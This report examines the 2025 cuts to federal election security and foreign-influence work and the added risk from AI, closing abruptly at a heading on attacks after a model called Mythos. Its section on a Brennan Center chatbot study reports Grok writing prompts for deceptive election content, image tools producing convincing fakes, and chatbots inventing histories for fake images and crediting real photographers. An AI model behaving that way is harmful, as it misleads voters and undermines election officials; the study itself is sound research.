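# The Brennan Center for Justice on the 2025 cuts to federal election security and the threat from AI

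## What help did election offices get from the federal government, and what was cut in 2025?

States run elections in the United States, including those for president and Congress, and leave most of the daily work to county and municipal officials. Many of these local offices are small and have no computer security staff. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, several federal agencies began helping them protect voter registration databases, voting machines and websites from hackers. Federal agencies also began tracking covert foreign attempts to sway voters. In 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew much of that help. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that this leaves election officials exposed just as artificial intelligence makes deception and hacking cheaper.

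The Brennan Center calls itself independent and nonpartisan, though some press reports call it left-leaning. It has a stake in the wider fight over elections because it is challenging in court President Trump's March 2025 executive order on elections. Its main authors on election security are Lawrence Norden, vice president of its Elections and Government Program, and Derek Tisler. Norden wrote *How the Federal Government Is Undermining Election Security* (2025) when the cuts were a few weeks old. His *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) gave a fuller account a year later to Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee. Tisler has written on how election officials prepare for AI cyberattacks and, with Chris McIsaac of the free-market R Street Institute, on what states can do to make up for the cuts.

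### What the agencies did for a county office

Election offices could choose whether to accept federal help. On January 6, 2017, after Russian hackers had scanned state election systems and tried to get into them, Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure. This put voter rolls, voting machines, polling places and the people who run them in the same category as power grids and water utilities. Election offices could now ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for the monitoring, risk assessments and emergency help it already offered to others. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inside DHS to do this work. Norden points out that most of this system dates from Trump's first term. The timeline supports this, although the designation itself came two weeks before his inauguration.

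Election offices that signed up for CISA's vulnerability scanning got a weekly report on known weaknesses in their systems, so that they could fix them before an attacker found them. CISA staff also carried out cybersecurity and physical security assessments, in which they examined an election office, polling place or counting center and recommended changes. They ran tabletop exercises too, where officials talk through their response to an imagined incident. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* lists over 700 cybersecurity assessments, nearly 1,300 physical security assessments, 200 tabletop exercises and more than 500 trainings for election offices since January 2023. Almost 1,000 organisations were getting the weekly scans. CISA had also hired ten regional election security advisers, all former election officials, to help offices find and use these services.

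Norden describes the assessments as work for "local election jurisdictions", but CISA wrote of "election stakeholders", which can also include state offices and the companies that supply voting technology. The Brennan Center's *The Trump Administration Is Going After Our Elections Too* puts the number of local election officials at nearly 10,000. Even if every recipient was a local office, the weekly scans would have reached about one in ten local offices and the cybersecurity assessments about one in fourteen, so most had neither in those two years.

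Election offices also shared warnings through the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or EI-ISAC, which the Center for Internet Security, a New York nonprofit, ran with CISA's money from 2018. Offices and vendors reported threats they saw, and the EI-ISAC warned everyone else. Without it, a county clerk who received a threatening email had no way of knowing whether clerks in other states had received it too. A few days after the 2024 election, the EI-ISAC alerted offices to a new round of emailed bomb threats, with the source of the emails and instructions for anyone who got one, according to Votebeat's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025).

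The nonprofit also supplied "Albert" sensors, which watch a network for signs of attack. Scott McDonell, the clerk of Dane County, Wisconsin, said in CyberScoop's *CISA completed its election security review. It won't make the results public* that a sensor monitored the county's network during off hours and that a private replacement would cost far more. On Election Day 2024, the nonprofit ran a situation room for about 1,300 participants. It received roughly 50 reports, over half of them about scanning or attempts to guess passwords, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). A sister network, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), served all state and local governments, including election offices.

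Other units worked on foreign influence operations, which are a foreign state's covert attempts to sway what voters believe. FBI Director Christopher Wray set up the Foreign Influence Task Force in the fall of 2017, according to an FBI announcement carried by HSToday. Its agents investigated these operations and told technology companies who was behind suspicious accounts. The companies then decided under their own rules what to do about the accounts, Voice of America reported. CISA had its own team from May 2018, which worked closely with the FBI's, according to CISA's *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force*. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), led the coordination of intelligence on foreign influence.

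County offices mostly benefited from this work indirectly. When a video of someone ripping up Pennsylvania ballots spread online in October 2024, federal agencies quickly identified it as Russian disinformation, Newsday reported, so local officials did not have to make that case alone. Sometimes the help was more direct. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, recalled that in 2023 federal officials warned of a suspicious envelope early enough for someone to intercept it.

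### The cuts in order

Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on February 5, 2025, in one sentence of a Department of Justice memo, *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). She wrote that the change would free resources for more pressing priorities and end "risks of further weaponization". The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who work for foreign powers to register, and the memo also limited criminal enforcement of the act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

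Cuts at CISA followed within days. NPR (2025) reported that by February 11 the agency had put the ten regional advisers and its staff working on foreign disinformation on leave. On February 14 Bridget Bean, the acting director, told employees in a memo that CISA was pausing all election security activities until it had reviewed them and was ending its funding of the EI-ISAC. The next day a DHS official said more than 130 CISA employees had been dismissed in a mass firing of probationary staff.

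Norden's explainer includes the election advisers in those 130, but Newsday's report from that weekend did not make clear whether the dismissals included 17 election staff who were already on leave. Either way, CISA had eliminated its whole election security team by January 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA finished its review in early March and refused to publish it, calling it an internal document. In April, Padilla and Morelle (2025), the senior Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee elections, wrote for a third time to ask for a copy.

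CISA cut funding for the two information networks in stages, which explains why accounts of the cuts differ. On March 3 it told election officials that it was cutting all funding for the EI-ISAC, and the Center for Internet Security soon stopped supporting that network. On March 6 CISA cancelled ten categories of work at the MS-ISAC, including threat analysis and incident response, but kept funding others, such as the federally funded Albert sensors. The cuts came to $10 million. The Center for Internet Security had received $27 million from CISA in fiscal 2024, according to Votebeat's *Election officials face limited options as federal security resources fall away* (2025), so the MS-ISAC could continue in reduced form.

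The nonprofit paid for the cancelled MS-ISAC work until September 30, the day CISA's agreement with it ended. MS-ISAC then switched to paid membership, as described in Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). Former EI-ISAC members have to buy an MS-ISAC membership to keep their benefits, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Some offices also faced a legal obstacle, because several states ban private funding of election offices. In March, the nonprofit advised offices to consult a lawyer before accepting services that the federal government no longer paid for.

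CISA removed the services it had built specifically for elections but kept its general services available to election offices. In a letter to Representative Joseph Morelle dated March 4, CISA (2025) confirmed the pause on election work but said election offices would keep the same access to assessments, planning help and tabletop exercises as any other critical infrastructure. When the MS-ISAC agreement ran out, CISA was still advertising free scanning and vulnerability assessments to state and local governments.

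Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, was presumably referring to that catalogue when he told a House committee in January 2026 that election security services "remain fully in place". His statement is hard to defend as a description of 2025, since the advisers and the EI-ISAC were election security services and both had gone. The Brennan Center had warned in February 2025 that support could continue in name while local officials felt very little benefit.

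The State Department's Global Engagement Center coordinated the government's response to foreign propaganda around the world. Its legal authority ended on December 23, 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, because Congress had declined to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024). The State Department reorganised it into a lower-profile successor, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on April 16, 2025, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The Brennan Center's July 2026 essay, *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), lists the original center's closure among the Trump administration's cuts. The administration also conflates the two events, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later credited Trump and Rubio,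 together with Congress, with shutting the original office in 2025.

The last of the main cuts came on August 20, 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation of ODNI. Norden told the House forum that Gabbard had "dissolved" the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The July 2026 essay accurately describes the center as scaled back, with many of its duties reassigned to other offices. In its fact sheet on the reorganisation, ODNI called the center redundant and accused it of helping to censor political opponents, but did not announce that it would be abolished. ODNI said it would "refocus" the center's functions and move the core ones, with their expertise, to its Mission Integration staff and the National Intelligence Council.

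Norden's word is still close to accurate in practice. The center can legally exist until the end of 2028, but in Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*, Emerson Brooking, who studies foreign disinformation at the Atlantic Council, said Gabbard was terminating it "in all but name". ODNI did not say how many analysts would move with the work. It expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about one percent of the savings it claimed for the whole reorganisation.

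Sources give different figures for ODNI's overall staff cut. The Brennan Center's figure, roughly 30 percent or more than 500 people, covers departures that had already happened by August. ODNI (2025) promised a reduction of over 40 percent by the end of September in its press release and nearly 50 percent in its fact sheet. Defense One (2025) put the reduction at about 35 percent once the new cuts took effect, from a starting staff of slightly under 2,000.

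### CISA's staff and budget since then

Most of the people who left CISA in 2025 took a buyout. Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) reports that about 174 had accepted the first offer by March 28, about 600 took the second, and roughly 1,000 people in all had left by early June. A CISA employee gave Cybersecurity Dive the same total, excluding contractors, and estimated that around 2,200 people remained, well below the 2,649 positions the White House had just proposed for fiscal 2026. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reports more layoffs in October. According to an internal CISA report that surfaced at the January 2026 hearing, at least 998 employees had quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere.

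The 998 departures were 31 percent of a workforce of about 3,200, which is the "nearly a third" of most accounts, but 27 percent of the 3,732 positions in CISA's budget, some of which were evidently vacant. According to the July 2026 essay, "hundreds more positions have been reassigned". The internal report listed only 65 forced reassignments to other agencies and included them in the 998, so the essay must be counting later moves or using a wider definition.

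These totals don't measure the loss to election work. Reporters identified small groups: ten regional advisers, 17 election staff on leave, and about a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation. These groups probably overlap. CISA lost about a third of its staff overall and nearly all of its election specialists.

For fiscal 2027, the president proposed cutting CISA again. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* puts the cut at up to $707 million and 766 full-time employees. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report $700 million and a possible 900 layoffs. The staff figures probably differ because one source counts budgeted positions and the other counts filled jobs. Meanwhile, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people, and the agency resumed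 some election work that August and September. Also in August, a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), signed by other House Democrats as well, asked Congress's audit office to examine how the staff losses had affected CISA's programs and services. The signers wrote that "little is known" about those effects.

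## How do the cuts to work on foreign influence matter when AI makes deception cheap?

Foreign states used generative AI to try to sway American voters in 2024. In an essay on July 15, 2026, less than four months before the midterm elections, the Brennan Center argued that AI is making such influence operations larger and harder to detect. It said the federal government has a "distinct advantage" in detecting them, but is "underprepared" because it has cut the teams that did this work, while Iran, China and Russia have strong reasons to influence the election. If that is right, voters and local officials will get fewer and later warnings.

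The essay is concerned with foreign influence on what voters believe. It says there is no evidence that a foreign government has successfully interfered with voting machines or vote counting in past US elections.

### The evidence for each premise

The claim about 2024 has the best support. A Russian operation called Doppelganger built fake websites to spread divisive stories, and the Justice Department exposed it, according to PBS's *U.S. cybersecurity officials warn of foreign efforts to sow doubt and chaos*. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that ads made with generative AI promoted some of the sites. Intelligence officials also warned the public that year about deepfake videos that spread false information about Kamala Harris, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

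There is also good evidence that AI makes these operations larger. On election night in 2024, Cait Conley, then a senior adviser at CISA, told reporters that generative AI was increasing the scale and sophistication of foreign influence activity, but she didn't think it had created new security concerns (Livesay, 2024, *CISA’s Conley*). By 2026 the tools were better and easier to use. In *Testimony of Lawrence Norden*, Norden (2026) told Senate Democrats that even unsophisticated actors could now make convincing election disinformation instantly.

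The essay's claim that AI makes operations harder to detect is convincing for ordinary readers and busy editors, but less so for specialists. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate outlets published them. In 2024, before the cuts, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that the country had greatly improved its ability to detect fake content, according to *Now armed with AI, America's adversaries will try to influence election* (Klepper and Tucker).

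The essay asserts that the federal government has an advantage in detecting foreign influence, but doesn't compare it with anyone else. The claim is plausible because the FBI can get court orders for account records and intelligence agencies can intercept foreign communications, while outside researchers work mostly from public posts. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Newsday that only the FBI could do some parts of the work and that its task force "will be missed in 2026 and beyond".

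The cuts are documented, but their effect on warnings is an inference, and ODNI disputes it. In 2026 Gabbard put two officials jointly in charge of coordinating intelligence on election threats. Her spokesperson said ODNI was giving briefings "on par with" those of earlier election years, and the two officials told congressional staff they would keep the existing rules for notifying people about foreign interference. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accepted that the intelligence agencies might still find something, but he asked The Record how the warning would reach local election officials now that CISA had lost so many people.

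Norden went further in his testimony than the essay did, saying the closures were "leaving states blind" to what foreign adversaries were doing. That is too strong, because states can still learn a good deal from technology companies and independent researchers. In the Brennan Center's own *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, Tisler (2026) used threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors to describe how foreign tactics were changing, although he said they offered only "a glimpse".

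### The Pennsylvania ballot video

A fake video that appeared to show someone ripping up mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, began spreading on October 24, 2024. The county's board of elections announced the same day that the materials in it were not genuine. On October 25 the FBI, ODNI and CISA issued a joint statement that blamed Russian actors and noted that the county had already debunked the video. The federal teams' contribution was therefore to attribute the fake. Newsday does not describe the video as AI-made, so the case is evidence of how officials respond to a foreign fake, but not of what AI adds to one.

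The county did not need federal help to spot the fake, because its staff knew what their own envelopes looked like. No federal agency was responsible for this part of the response, so the cuts did not affect it. The county was much less able to work out who had made the video, and the federal agencies did that work. All three agencies behind the statement have since cut back their work on foreign influence.

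The agencies could still put out a joint statement like that one. In February 2025, David Salvo of the German Marshall Fund, which runs a project on foreign interference, expected some FBI officers to keep watching this activity. But he doubted whether "the political masters care all that much", and thought they might tell the officers to stop.

### A similar case in 2026

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms and the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of sexual assault. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, judged that AI had probably generated it. A second video used the name and photograph of a former intern to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. Farid called that one a "fairly low-tech fake", according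 to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

Outside researchers identified the likely source quickly. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tied the Talarico video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had also targeted Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, in 2024. Linvill reached the same view after finding that accounts sharing the new material had shared Storm-1516's earlier videos.

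The federal government knew about the wider campaign. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026) reports that Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, that week described a classified intelligence report that Moscow was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and the elections. The agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack the election system or campaign networks.

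The government seems to have made no public statement this time. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the new ones. In *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, Shalev (2026) looked for a statement from ODNI, the FBI or CISA naming Russia and had found none by the night of November 2. Shalev writes a newsletter that is hostile to the administration, and one writer's search can't prove that no statement exists. If he is right, the government had said nothing publicly about the Talarico video for nearly two weeks, whereas in 2024 it named Russia in a day.

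This comparison supports part of the Brennan Center's argument and weakens another. US intelligence agencies could evidently still detect a Russian campaign after the cuts, but they told Congress in secret, and the public had to rely on private researchers. The shortage of staff could explain the silence, but so could a decision by political leaders not to speak, which Salvo had feared. Rehiring the analysts would fix the problem only if staffing was the cause.

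The fake Pennsylvania video was about ballots, so a county election office could rebut it and had good reason to want federal support. But a county clerk has no special knowledge of a candidate's conduct, which was the subject of the fake Talarico video.

### Can technology companies fill the gap?

The July essay says there is "some comfort" in the fact that social media and AI companies can do part of the detection themselves. They have found networks of coordinated bots before, and AI companies can look for suspicious use of their APIs, which let other software request large amounts of AI-generated content. The Brennan Center wants the companies to do more of this and publish regular reports on what they find.

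OpenAI's Iranian case shows what this can achieve. Results were more mixed for the Talarico video. X suspended the account that posted it, but only after the video had drawn more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A week after the Talarico video appeared, copies of it and the Brown video were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

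Companies can also drop this work whenever they like. Before the 2024 election, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference promising to limit AI's harm to elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden said that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises.

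Before 2025, the companies had help from the FBI's task force, which told them who was behind suspicious accounts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported in October that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening. Norden told the Senate forum that independent monitoring of social media had also declined, partly because of political attacks on research organisations.

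### The Brennan Center's chatbot study

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would endorse false claims about elections, whether AI tools would produce fake evidence for such claims, and whether chatbots could recognise that evidence as fake. It published the results in an August brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, by Norden and six co-authors.

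To test how chatbots handle false claims, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and social media posts of real election deniers. They asked six chatbots about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even after repeated challenges. Norden had expected them to give in under pressure, since chatbots tend to agree with the person asking.

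The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained a factual error or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, so about one in six must have had both. In one case, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

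Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages, including those of CISA and the Department of Justice, and that many were broken because the administration had taken the pages down. This is a less obvious effect of the federal withdrawal, since chatbots' answers about election security may depend on federal pages, some of which no longer exist. Norden also worried about how chatbots would respond if agencies they had learned to treat as reliable began publishing false information.

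The results on fake evidence were worse. Most of the chatbots refused to write a hundred prompts for deceptive election content, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing fakes, including false documents and scenes of events that never happened. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise fake images as fake, even ones they had made themselves. Some invented a history for the picture and credited it to a real photographer.

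California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires companies to embed data in AI-generated images that shows where the images came from, but it does not require a format that other companies' tools can read. Norden said in August that Gemini was the only chatbot that had looked for this data and improved as a result. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a later test in which most chatbots still did not look for the data.

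The Brennan Center tested six image generators again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company, evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now responded to the prompts with cartoons instead of realistic images. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake federal document it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

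These tests are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't measure how often people use them this way or whether voters believe the results. The conspiracy theories in the study were also old, and fact-checkers have been rebutting them for years. Norden replies that new election rumours nearly always repeat old themes, so chatbots should be able to handle them.

The Talarico video is a counterexample, at least for claims about candidates. Almost a day after it appeared, Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating its accusation, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, explained in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations that when a claim is new, there may be no reliable source that contradicts it, so a chatbot finds only the false version.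 This supports the Brennan Center's case for quick federal attribution better than its own study does, because a public statement on the first day would have given the chatbots something accurate to find. Brandt puts the responsibility on AI companies, which she thinks should tell users when a claim has few sources.

### The censorship objection

The administration and its allies defend the cuts by saying that federal work on disinformation had become a way to suppress conservatives' speech. Kristi Noem said at her confirmation hearing for secretary of homeland security that CISA had strayed "far off mission". Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the FBI task force "highly politicized" and welcomed its closure. When CISA put election staff on leave in February 2025, DHS said it was reviewing the agency's election work "with a particular focus on any work related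 to mis-, dis-, and malinformation".

This objection has had some success in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the FBI and CISA had probably violated the First Amendment by pushing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown they had standing to sue, and did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. While the case was pending, the Biden administration stopped talking to the platforms for months and resumed in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber, intel chiefs confident in election security but AI-manipulated content poses challenges* (2024).

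The complaint is mostly about Americans' posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election, while the disbanded units worked on covert operations by foreign states. That is a fair reply to the complaint, but the two subjects overlap. Russia tries to spread its messages through Americans where it can, and in 2024 it secretly paid prominent right-leaning American influencers. Foreign fakes also spread mainly when real people share them. An agency that tracks a foreign campaign will therefore end up looking at what Americans post.

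The objection is strongest against private contact between officials and platforms, where the public can't see whether a tip amounts to pressure, and much weaker against public statements. When the FBI, ODNI and CISA blamed Russia for the Pennsylvania video, they added information and didn't ask anyone to delete anything. The R Street Institute, which opposes most regulation of election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, wants others to answer false content with "truthful counterspeech", and a prompt federal attribution would do that. The administration could have restricted contact with platforms while keeping the specialists who prepared such statements.

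Some Republicans also take the threat seriously. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, told The Record that foreign adversaries could have "significant influence" at the state or congressional district level. The Brennan Center's essay notes that the administration has warned about foreign disinformation during the conflict with Iran.

### How much does AI disinformation affect voters?

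AI did less damage in 2024 than many people had feared. That October, the Atlantic Council wrote that few deepfakes had the expected impact and that most people treated them "more like memes than credible evidence". The R Street Institute agrees and thinks a meaningful effect on election results is unlikely. A researcher named Trielli told News From The States that disinformation would matter much less if people were not already primed to believe it. If so, making disinformation cheaper to produce may matter less than it seems to, because the number of people willing to believe a claim limits its effect.

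Raw view counts from 2026 are weak evidence that foreign influence campaigns change minds. Another Russian network, known as Matryoshka, spread AI videos in which fake celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats. Its posts could reach 200,000 views in an hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts, because the operators were inflating the numbers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Meduza. The Talarico video, from a different network, had more than 1.3 million views on one post, but even real views do not show that it changed anyone's mind.

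However, the sceptics' evidence comes from 2024, when the federal teams were still in place and often exposed foreign operations. The calm that year could mean that AI fakes don't persuade many people, or that officials and researchers dealt with them well. If people did treat deepfakes as memes, that would protect them with or without an FBI task force, so the first explanation probably accounts for much of the calm. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking this for stability.

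The way people get information has also changed since then. CyberScoop reported that about half of US adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they had used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024, and that a quarter used one daily. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said influence operations were now shaping their material for AI tools to pick up. People may doubt a strange video on X but trust the same claim when a chatbot repeats it, so the scepticism that helped in 2024 may help less with chatbots.

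## Do the cuts leave election systems more open to AI-assisted cyberattacks?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic decided that a public release would be too dangerous. Instead, according to Whelan's *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* (2026), it gave about fifty organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems. Tisler set out a response that month in the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026).

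Tisler accepts that a model like Mythos could let amateurs do what once took a sophisticated attacker such as a foreign state, and that similar tools will probably spread. But he argues that the danger differs "only in degree" from what election officials have prepared for since 2016. He notes that some security experts with access to Mythos said a human researcher could have found the flaws the model found.

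The Brennan Center first made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (October 2023). Ron Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, told the Center that generative AI was "an amplifier" for attackers. The experts it interviewed thought election offices could cope in 2024 with known safeguards, but were less sure about later years. Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation expected AI to help both attackers and defenders and called the net outcome "wildly uncertain". The brief also called CISA the most critical federal agency in this work.

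The Center says that the cuts are a serious threat, but also that existing safeguards will keep protecting elections. Whether both can be true depends on which safeguards needed federal help.

### Which defences relied on the federal government?

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Offices can turn it on and maintain it themselves. Most states require it for everyone who uses their voter registration database, according to a survey of state officials that Tisler cites. Most also monitor the network around the database and make regular backups. States can make backups without federal help, but monitoring partly relied on it because CISA paid for some of the Albert sensors.

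Scanning and testing relied more heavily on CISA, which did the work for free. Weakening them is risky when attackers have AI that finds flaws, because the obvious defence is to find the flaws first. An election office with the money can hire a private contractor to do the same work.

Shared warnings depended on the federal government most of all, and a single state can't recreate a national network like the EI-ISAC alone.

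Paper records are in a much better position. In 2016, about a quarter of votes had no paper record, but nearly every vote now has one that officials can check by hand. Federal grants for election technology, which totaled over $1 billion between 2018 and 2024, helped bring this about. States still have the equipment after the 2025 cuts, but they will eventually have to replace it. States also require backups in case technology fails on election day, such as pre-printed ballots and paper pollbooks (the lists poll workers use to check who is registered).

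Paper ballots protect the count only if officials check them. The Brennan Center reported in 2023 that, as of 2022, eight states required no post-election audit. Of the other 42, only 33 required workers to check a sample of ballots by hand. Five required risk-limiting audits, which use statistics to decide how many randomly chosen ballots officials must check to confirm the outcome. Tisler's 2026 article does not mention these gaps. They come from state law, so the federal cuts did not cause or worsen them.

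### Disruption is more likely than a changed result

Federal help mostly went toward keeping attackers out and warning others about them. States and counties control the paper ballots and the checks that protect the result. The cuts could therefore let more attacks succeed without making a false result much more likely, so the Center's two claims are compatible.

In the 2016 election, for example, Russian military intelligence targeted 122 local election officials, and the FBI later confirmed that hackers had breached two county election departments. In one of them, Washington County, Florida, the hackers reached voter files, but there is no evidence that they affected the vote count.

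Tisler's assurance that eligible voters will be able to vote is weaker than his assurance about the count. If an attacker quietly altered registration records before an election, a paper pollbook printed from the same database would repeat the errors, and paper ballots would not help voters missing from the list. Federal law lets those voters cast provisional ballots, which officials check later, but thousands of these ballots would cause long queues and slow the results. The best protection is to notice the change early and restore a backup, and federal support helped officials notice such changes.

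An attack can also do damage without touching votes or voter records, as happened in Arizona four months after CISA paused its election work.

### The Arizona breach

Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, wrote to federal officials on March 7, 2025, to ask what election security help would remain. He got no reply, according to his office's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026).

On June 23, security software alerted his office to suspicious activity on the server behind its candidate portal, where candidates post photographs and filings. An intruder was replacing candidates' photographs on the state's results pages for elections from 2016 to 2024 with an image of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic republic. Staff spotted the intrusion quickly but learned about the altered results pages only the next day, when a member of the public told them, according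 to Votebeat's *Hackers who breached Arizona election website aimed at other targets, too* (2025).

The intruder did not reach the voter registration database, and the vote totals came from a different server. The secretary of state's office blocked the intruder and shut down the portal, but attempts to get back in continued for about a week. Arizona's own Department of Homeland Security, the National Guard and a private security company helped with the response.

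State officials had "moderate confidence" that the Iranian government or its affiliates were responsible, partly because the breach came two days after the United States bombed Iran. They have not said that the attackers used AI.

The breach is weak evidence that the federal cuts made Arizona's systems easier to attack. The portal was old and lacked modern security features, and Fontes had been asking the state legislature for money to replace such systems since 2023. His office says it has requested more than $17 million for cybersecurity and new technology since then, and that lawmakers have provided only temporary or partial funding. A CISA assessment might have found the specific weakness, but the office already knew the system was a risk.

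The breach is better evidence that cooperation with CISA has weakened. Fontes decided not to tell the agency immediately. He said the Trump administration had "politicized and weakened" it, and that his office had lost confidence in its ability to work in good faith.

The state's homeland security department did contact the FBI and gave CISA some technical details without naming the office involved. With only those details, CISA could check whether it had seen the attacker before, but it could not warn other states that someone was targeting election offices. This mattered because the same attackers had tried to get into systems in other states. Arizona learned of those attempts from election security staff elsewhere, through the National Association of Secretaries of State, so some warnings got through without CISA.

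Federal and Arizona officials disagree about how much CISA helped. A spokesperson for the federal DHS said in CyberScoop's *After website hack, Arizona election officials unload on Trump’s CISA* that Arizona had asked for assistance in late June and that CISA had since helped directly. Fontes's office says it contained the attack without meaningful help from CISA. Both accounts could be true if the state's homeland security department made the request while Fontes's office limited its own contact with CISA.

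Fontes's decision also drew a complaint from a Republican critic named Gillette, who cited federal reporting laws and accused him of failing to report the attack, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Complaint Filed Against Secretary of State Fontes*. Fontes's office now argues that turning shared warnings into a political dispute discourages other organisations from sharing them. That worry is reasonable, but Fontes's decision to hold back from CISA also limited what others could learn.

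### Why lost trust may outlast lost money

Norden told House Democrats that the erosion of trust was "perhaps most damaging of all" and used the Arizona breach as his example. He thinks some officials would be slow to work with CISA again, whatever services it offered. He quotes Fontes as saying Arizona had no federal cybersecurity advisers, but the remark came from Michael Moore, the chief information security officer in Fontes's office.

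Moore's complaints were more about capacity than politics. He told CyberScoop that attackers began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software on a Friday in July 2025, but he received no email from CISA until Monday morning, after the damage was done. More staff could speed up such warnings, but Fontes's doubts about CISA's good faith are harder to resolve.

Events in July 2026 support Norden's view. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, announced that CISA's resources would again be available to states before the midterms. In the same remarks he demanded that states check their voter rolls against a DHS database and threatened to withhold grants from states that refused. Fontes's office replied with ten questions, including how CISA would protect sensitive state information from political misuse and whether its help came with conditions.

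Arizona had good reason to ask, because the Justice Department had sued the state in January 2026 to get its detailed voter records. A federal judge dismissed the case in April. A state that has just fought the federal government over its voter list will hesitate to let a federal agency examine the system that holds it. The budget cuts are therefore only part of the reason for the distrust, and reversing them would not be enough to restore cooperation.

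Fontes is a Democrat in open conflict with the administration, so his views may not be typical. But *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reported similar distrust among other election officials shortly before the midterms. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) described officials who felt they had to follow federal directives they distrusted or else risk a criminal investigation.

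### AI-assisted attacks after Mythos

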